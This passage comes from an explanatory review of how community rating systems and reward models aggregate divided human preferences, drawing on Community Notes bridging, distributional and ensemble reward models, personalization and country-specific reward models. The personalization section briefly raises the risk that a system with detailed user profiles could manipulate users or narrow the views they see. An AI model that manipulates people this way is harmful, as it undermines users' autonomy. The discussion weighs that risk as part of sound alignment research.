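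The rule also makes it harder for manipulators to suppress notes but easier to get them published. One established account could suppress 6% of targeted notes instead of 24%, but five accounts could get 18% of targeted notes published instead of 4%. The rule would help groups that supply few ratings, such as speakers of small languages, but would do little for viewpoints held by only one side, because a note must match the support that earlier notes received from both sides.

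### After majority rule

Community Notes originally used a form of majority rule, in which a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive. If 95% of raters were on one side, a note rated positively by 90% of that side and 10% of the other would have passed with 86%. X replaced this rule with bridging at the end of February 2022.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after. Raters' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two clusters, even among people active in both periods. Alignment, which measures how cleanly contributors split into two opposing camps, fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But contributors disagreed more often, with the share of negative relationships between them rising from 32% to 39%.

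The study can't establish that bridging caused this, because the number of raters doubled and the wider news changed over the same period. It is also weak evidence on whether the notes improved. Ten outside evaluators judged each of 160 notes, and later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bertani and colleagues drew the notes at random from each period, whether or not X had published them, so the test doesn't measure how well either rule selects notes.

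Agreement across viewpoints often doesn't last. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that 30% of the 43,782 notes X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later lost their helpful status. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to lose it. Displaying a note immediately raised the number of ratings by 39%. People whose past ratings resembled those of the note's author became more supportive, while people with opposing records became more negative.

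Those opponents gave only 8% of the ratings in the four hours before and after a note appeared. When Chuai and colleagues reran the scoring without the opponents' later ratings, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that polarized or strategic ratings removed many good notes. However, leaving out a note's critics would normally raise its score, and the data can't separate strategic ratings from sincere ones. In some of the removals, a minority may have been using the veto that bridging is meant to give it.

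### What happens to raters who dissent

X scores notes in two rounds, and some people's ratings count only in the first. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* explains that a rater must score at least 0.66 on

$$\frac{s-10h}{t}$$

where $t$ is the number of early ratings that a person gave to notes that were later classified as helpful or not helpful, $s$ is the number that matched the outcome, and $h$ is the number of highly abusive notes the person rated as helpful. With ten such ratings, someone who differs from the outcome three times stays in, and someone who differs four times is out.

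Committed partisans on both sides can pass the filter because the outcome depends on bridging rather than a simple majority, and notes that never get a classification don't count. People who object to notes that both main sides accept, as someone at one end of the second factor might, are at greater risk of failing.

No study in this literature measures how many consistent dissenters the filter removes. Bertani and colleagues counted 12,813 raters in the seven months after the 2022 change, of whom the scoring used 2,171, but the excluded raters include people dropped for giving too few ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the filter on simulated raters with various biases. The pattern of errors was much the same with the filter on or off, so in those simulations the filter did little to correct the biases it might be expected to catch.

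A separate rule gives raters a reason to hide their dissent. Since September 2022, new contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcomes. Alimohammadi and colleagues model someone in this position as reporting

$$a=\rho\,r+(1-\rho)\,m$$

where $r$ is the person's honest rating, $m$ is the outcome they expect, and $\rho$ is the weight they give to honesty. With $\rho=0.5$, a person who would honestly give 0.1 but expects an outcome of 0.9 reports 0.5. If everyone does this, the gaps between people's ratings shrink by half before any algorithm receives them.

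The data fit this account. After the rule took effect, the share of raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint line fell from 42% to 36%. The share of their ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Among 1,202 people active before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Other explanations are possible, because X loosened its definition of a helpful note at around the same time and every contributor faced the new rule. The finding matters to AI developers because contractors may also drop raters for low agreement, as Nvidia's did for HelpSteer2.

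Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency instead. They fit the model once, calculate its average squared error on each rater's ratings, $\hat\sigma_u^2$, and refit it with those ratings weighted by $1/\hat\sigma_u^2$. Someone who reliably dislikes one side's notes is easy to predict, so they keep their influence. On later ratings, the method reduced the median error by 28% and the mean error by 6%.

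But the model can predict a rater well only if it can represent their views. Someone who consistently judges notes by how far they trust institutions could look erratic to a one-factor model. If the model's typical error is 0.4 for that person and 0.1 for a conventional partisan, the partisan's ratings get 16 times the weight. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) also propose a separate quality parameter for each rater, again with a single factor. Adding a second factor before weighting raters by consistency would reduce this risk.

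### Common ground and a minority's own position

Bridging finds what people on different sides can accept, whereas representing a minority means showing what its members want even if others reject it. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Jay Baxter of the Community Notes team accepts that no note appears when people who disagreed in the past can't agree on one, arguing that a note without such agreement has limited use because it may not change anyone's mind. That position is reasonable for fact-checking, but as a rule for training an AI system, it would favor answers that nobody strongly objects to and leave out answers that only a minority wants.

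*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that pursued both aims in separate stages. It ran from April to July 2024 and had more than 100 participants. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues, in which each group set out its values, its hopes for the future, and its "red lines", or acts it would not accept. One red line for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza was a call for forced displacement. These statements needed support only within the group that made them.

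About 120 people then joined a dialogue across all three groups. Participants wrote statements and voted on a sample of each other's, and software predicted the missing votes. The organizers selected statements in two ways. One ranked each statement by its level of agreement in whichever group agreed least:

$$a_{\min}(s)=\min_G a(s,G)$$

where $a(s,G)$ is the share of group $G$ that agrees with statement $s$. The other fitted the Community Notes model to the votes, with agreement in place of helpfulness, and picked statements with a high $i_s$ and a viewpoint factor near zero. Using both reduced the risk of losing a good statement because of one wrong prediction about a small subgroup. A language model condensed the selected statements, and local experts reviewed the results.

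Everyone then voted on every final statement, so the published results contain no predicted votes. At least 84% of each group supported each of the ten statements. The participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, so these figures don't describe Israelis or Palestinians in general.

Konya and colleagues warn that selecting for agreement favors bland statements over specific ones. The five messages to people in the region partly fit this pattern. A call to recognize both peoples' right to self-determination had at least 96% support in every group, while a demand to end the occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest minimum support across groups of the five, at 84%. Yet participants ranked that demand second in importance.

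The final vote could reveal when the software had wrongly predicted that all sides would accept a statement. But if the software predicted that a group would reject a statement, that statement never reached the ballot, so the vote could not show whether the prediction was wrong.

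## Tests of reward models designed to represent disagreement

Community Notes, like an ordinary reward model, reduces everyone's ratings of an item to one score. Researchers have designed other models that keep more of the disagreement. MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF learn a reward for each group of raters. Other designs predict a range of scores for each response, combine the votes of several reward models, or learn a reward for each person or country. Another sets a system's outputs directly from each group's estimated share.

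### A range of scores for each response

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), which predicts a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution suggests that people value the response differently. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and gives the chance that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ as

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

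where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A categorical version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can show two opposed camps as two peaks. Neither version uses rater IDs.

The explained-variance test measures how much hidden context affects a whole dataset:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}$$

This is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The rest comes from anything the model has no data on, such as who the rater was.

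Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the test in their experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness labels, which they mixed in equal numbers.

| Training labels | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict. But a value of 0.53 corresponds to mixed labels in one column and unmixed labels in the other, so the figures are comparable only between models of the same design. The even mix made the conflict easy to find. If two groups' scores differ by a fixed amount, the variance this difference adds is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the smaller group's share. A 5% minority would add only about a fifth as much variance as an even split.

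A developer can score each response by the low end of its distribution, which penalizes responses that some raters would strongly reject. The next table shows the results on jailbreak prompts when Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile. All the models learned from both kinds of label.

| Scoring method | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
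| Mean and variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since both DPL models did worse than the ordinary one when scored by their averages. Cautious scoring protects people from responses they would hate, but it doesn't help a minority that needs something other people mildly dislike. In the Pell Grant example, a response that covers the grant is worth −1 to 80% of users and 10 to the rest. Its 1st percentile is −1, so it still ranks below a response worth 0 to everyone.

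The spread of scores is also hard to determine. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. If two responses' means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts a 76% preference, the same as if all three numbers were 10. This rescaling doesn't affect $r^2$, but adding a constant to all the means for one prompt does. That shift doesn't change any predictions either, because raters compare only responses to the same prompt.

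Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its value exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people place a response above 0 and 50% place it above 1, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69% place it above 0 and the other figure stays the same, the standard deviation is 2. The method beat other reward models on four datasets with divided raters. However, the extra labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so they may not reflect how people disagree. The synthetic judgments in *Beyond the Binary* have the same limitation.

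Even a correct distribution of scores for each response would not show which raters agree with each other. DPL treats a person's scores for two responses as independent. If two similar jokes delight the same half of raters and offend the other half, DPL's distributions imply that half of them love one joke and hate the other, when nobody does.

### Reward models that vote

Halpern and colleagues train sets of reward models to be pairwise calibrated, so that their weighted votes on each pair of responses match people's preferences.

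In principle, a small set of reward functions is enough. Picking $k$ raters at random and giving each one's true reward function a weight of $1/k$ produces an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/k$ on a pair where a share $p$ of people prefer one response. This is at most $1/(4k)$, so some set of 25 reward functions must have a mean squared error of 0.01 or less, equivalent to a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. However, developers can't observe raters' reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, under the standard assumption that P and NP differ.

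Their practical method adds one reward model at a time. The first learns from the vote shares, and each new one learns from the errors that remain. After each addition, the method recalculates all the weights.

Sets of eight reward models were trained on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM (where ten other reward models serve as the raters) and Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. On held-out prompts, sets of only two to four members had a lower error than any single reward model could achieve if its whole vote had to go to one response. The gains tapered off at about six members.

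Beating the best possible error for a single voter was easy on two of the four datasets. Two reward models that always vote against each other predict 50/50 for every pair of responses and contain no information about people's views. Their mean squared error is still lower than the best single voter's whenever the average majority share is below 75%. That share is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so these models would pass on both. They would fail on PersonalLLM (76%) and Reddit TL;DR (84%), where the results are better evidence of learning. A harder test would compare against the probabilities from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which can also express a split.

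Halpern and colleagues show that a set of reward functions doesn't need extreme members. They define a reward function's disagreement score as the probability that it ranks two responses differently from a random person. Let $D_{\min}$ be the lowest score any reward function can achieve. In a perfectly calibrated set, members with scores above $c\,D_{\min}$ hold at most $1/(c-1)$ of the total weight, for any $c\ge2$. Removing them leaves a mean squared error of at most $1/(c-1)^2$. Both bounds are looser when calibration is imperfect.

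The rule is meant to exclude reward functions that favor behavior most people reject, but it can also exclude a legitimate minority. If 90% of people always prefer short answers and 10% always prefer long ones, the majority's reward function has a disagreement score of 0.1 and the minority's has 0.9. With $c=6$, the cutoff is 0.6, so the minority's function is an outlier. Removing it adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error, even though the set no longer represents the minority.

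Pairwise calibration matches the share of people who prefer each response, but it doesn't recover who agrees with whom. Suppose people split 70/30 on each of two pairs of responses. A set of two reward models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is perfectly calibrated if the 0.3 model ranks the minority's choice higher on both pairs. A set of three with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 is also perfectly calibrated if each 0.3 model ranks the minority's choice higher on a different pair. The first set implies that 30% of people are in the minority on both pairs, while the second implies that 60% are in the minority on just one.

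Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and look for any calibrated set of reward models, without trying to recover the real groups. To check that the models weren't copies of one another, they had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, but this doesn't show that any model resembles a real person. To test that, Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking individual raters' labels, disagreement between pairs of raters, and correlations across items, all of which require rater IDs.

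Tying each model in a set to a real rater would preserve these links, but only with enough data from each rater. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* tested this approach with classifiers of abusive and hateful text. The approach worked well on two datasets whose raters had each given many labels. It did worse on another dataset, whose 670 raters had labeled varying numbers of texts, because each model had too little data to learn from.

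### A few numbers for each person

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same structure as SharedRep-RLHF, but for individual people instead of groups. The reward for person $h$ is

$$r_h(x,y)=\phi(x,y)\cdot w_h$$

where $\phi$ holds the shared features and $w_h$ holds one person's weights on them. To add a new person, a developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression on that person's choices.

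The main test used simulated raters. Barreto and colleagues chose 13 measurable traits of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and made each rater like or dislike every trait. The model learned its own features from the raters' choices on 60,829 pairs of responses, then adapted to 500 new raters. With 32 features and 10 judgments from each new rater, it predicted about 70% of their other choices correctly. It adapted well with 30 judgments, and more helped only slightly.

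In one comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary reward model without rater IDs, then refitted its final layer to each new user's 10 judgments. Refitting did not improve the model's performance. Pooled training had apparently lost the differences between users' preferences, so adding personal weights afterward couldn't restore them.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both now old, did no better than chance when they received the 10 judgments in a prompt.

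Real people would probably need to give more judgments than the simulated users, who never made mistakes. Even thirty judgments is more than the typical user supplied in the filtered version of PRISM. All 13 traits also mattered to every simulated user. If only a few raters care about a quality, the shared features may leave it out, and then no choice of weights can represent those raters.

A more realistic test used publicly available reward models in place of users. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least three of the 8 or 10 reward models disagreed with the majority, then adapted their method to a held-out reward model using 50 of its judgments. Reward features matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. But each reward model standing in for a user had been trained on many people's pooled choices, so these models probably differ from one another less than individual people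 do.

Barreto and colleagues also derived a bound on how much a model's error on new people can exceed its training error. Reducing this gap to zero requires more raters, not just more judgments from the same ones. For a fixed number of judgments, the bound is lowest when every judgment comes from a different person. But developers can't collect only one judgment per rater, because the model could then explain every choice by giving each rater whatever weights fit that choice.

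### Outputs in proportion to group size

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, work with anonymous comparisons and change how often a system gives each response. They define a group as everyone who shares a favorite response, and want the system to give each favorite at a rate close to its group's share of the population.

Anonymous comparisons don't reveal these shares, but they do limit them. If only 20% of people prefer response $i$ to its strongest rival, at most 20% can like $i$ best. With $p(i,j)$ the share who prefer $i$ to $j$, the upper limit and the resulting output frequency are

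$$u_i=\min_{j\ne i}p(i,j)\qquad\qquad \pi_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

With two responses, the method matches preferences exactly, so an 80/20 split produces an 80/20 mix of outputs. Now suppose that 50% of people rank three responses $a,b,c$, 30% rank them $b,c,a$, and 20% rank them $c,b,a$. The limits are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so the system outputs $a$ and $b$ about 42% of the time each and $c$ about 17% of the time. Response $b$ gets more than its 30% share because the other 70% of people rank it second.

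The method assumes that people never choose by mistake. If everyone prefers one good response to 20 bad ones, but raters pick the wrong response in 10% of comparisons, the limit is 0.9 for the good response and 0.1 for each bad one. These limits add up to 2.9, so the system would give the good response only 31% of the time. Kim and colleagues include a setting that shifts outputs toward responses with higher limits, which would reduce this problem but also makes the outputs less proportional.

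One test compared a proportional method with RLHF and Nash learning, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The proportionality score is the lowest ratio, across all films, of a film's share of the method's output to the share of people who like that film best. The proportional method scored 0.49, while RLHF and Nash learning both scored 0. But its recommendations beat randomly chosen films only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the other two.

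The method has not yet shown a clear benefit for language models. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, on comparisons from pairs of simulated groups that differed over expertise, informativeness or style. The proportional version scored slightly higher than direct preference optimization for expertise (0.54 versus 0.52), about the same for informativeness (0.14 for both), and lower for style (0.75 versus 0.80). Another language model classified the outputs, which adds some error to these scores.

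### Reward models for countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, from June 2026, presents a method called SCPO that trains a separate reward model for each country. It starts from a global reward model, which has learned from broad preference data. A filter removes most of the country's pairs on which the global model already agrees with the rater. SCPO then weights each remaining pair by

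$$W=\min\!\big(e^{(r_g(y^+)-r_g(y^-))/T},\,1\big)$$

where $r_g$ is the global model's score, $y^+$ is the response the rater chose, and $T$ controls how sharply the weights fall. With $T=1$, a pair gets a weight of 0.82 if the global model scores the rejected response 0.2 points higher, and 0.14 if it scores that response 2 points higher.

The researchers tested SCPO on PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The table gives average accuracy across the seven countries for two starting models. "Contradicting pairs" are those on which the rater and the global model disagree, so the global model gets all of them wrong.

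| Further training | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, contradicting pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

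On the OpenAssistant model, the tuned version had the highest overall accuracy, but on pairs where raters disagreed with the global model, it matched the raters hardly more often than ordinary training did. The untuned version looks better for preserving distinctive preferences, since it scored 13 points higher than ordinary training on those pairs and was slightly more accurate overall. On the larger Tülu 3 model, combining the filter and weights reduced overall accuracy.

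The filter's selection of pairs improved accuracy beyond any effect of shrinking the dataset. Accuracy was 63.7% with the informed filter and 60.3% when the researchers kept the same number of pairs at random and weighted them in the same way.

The researchers reduce the weight of choices that conflict strongly with the global model because, they argue, such choices are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views. The formula equally reduces the weight of a firmly held minority view that conflicts as strongly. The preferences that keep most of their weight often concern tone, style or depth of explanation.

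SCPO also pools everyone within a country, so the majority's preferences can override a minority's. The SCPO paper acknowledges this risk. Its data for every country were only in English.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Rater IDs needed? | Judgments needed per person | What it preserves | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | No | One | The spread of scores for each response | Mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels; jailbreak prompts |
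| Pairwise-calibrated sets | No | One, but several people must judge each pair | The share of people who prefer each response | Vote shares in four datasets, one with simulated raters |
| Reward features | Yes | Several in training; 10–50 from each new person | Individual preferences, as far as the shared features can express them | 500 simulated users; reward models acting as users |
| Population-proportional learning | No | One, if the data cover all pairs well | Approximate shares of people with each favorite | Film rankings; simulated groups |
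| SCPO | No, but each rater's country | No fixed minimum | Average preferences of each country, with strong departures softened | PRISM participants from seven countries; survey answers |

Only the reward-features method can preserve individual patterns of disagreement, but its main tests used no individual people's judgments. SCPO was tested on real people's choices, but its results are averages for countries.

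### Personal rewards and shared decisions

Learning each person's preferences separately avoids averaging them. Barreto and colleagues point out that even when users split 51/49 over two answers, a system that has learned each user's preference can give everyone the answer they prefer.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that developers should model each person's preferences individually. If someone has minority tastes in formality, detail and style, a pooled model will fit them badly in all three respects. The paper cites a system that can serve thousands of personal adapters, or small add-ons to a model, from a single GPU. It also cites improvements of 15–30% from personalization on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks, but this result doesn't show whether people with unusual preferences gained as much as others.

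The paper considers several objections to personalization. A detailed profile of someone's preferences could help a system manipulate them or surround them with views they already hold. If every user has a different model, auditors may also struggle to hold the developer to a common standard. In response, the paper proposes "bounded personalization", in which developers would let users set style and level of detail but would add safeguards on value-laden topics and keep the same rules for everyone on factual accuracy, safety and harm to others.

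Someone still has to choose those common rules, and people disagree about them, as raters do when they split over whether a chatbot should refuse a prompt. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) makes the objection more general, arguing that when an AI system's decision affects several people, knowing what each person wants doesn't settle what the system should do. For example, if two people would give a donated kidney to different patients, the system can still give it to only one of them.

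*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a three-stage method for turning personal rewards into a common decision. A developer first learns a reward model for each rater from a shared set of reward functions, much as in reward features. These personal models are the potential jurors, and the later stages apply democratic filtering and adapt the jury. The filter and jury rule then determine how much influence a minority has.

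Wojtowicz and colleagues compared such rules using 2,387 raters from Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between chatbot responses. They estimated each rater's preferences separately, then calculated how much each rater would gain or lose compared with choosing responses by coin flip. Maximizing the total gain, ordinary pooled training, and following a randomly chosen rater each left some raters worse off than a coin flip would.

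Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if training and deployment use the same questions, a pooled model has the same expected effect on each person as answering every question the way a randomly chosen rater would. The proof assumes that the system chooses responses with the probabilities the reward model predicts. Training that sharpens those probabilities, as RLHF with a small penalty does, favors the majority more.

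They also tested a floor that limits how much any person can lose. The method maximizes total gain but gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. It removed the worst losses, but the average gain fell as the floor rose. A small number of people caused most of that decrease.

On a single disputed question, a floor set at the coin-flip level works like MaxMin-RLHF. The system must give each response half the time, however small the minority, so the average gain is zero. With many questions, the system can do better by following the minority's preferences on the questions it cares about most. That again requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which can't be done from their choices alone.
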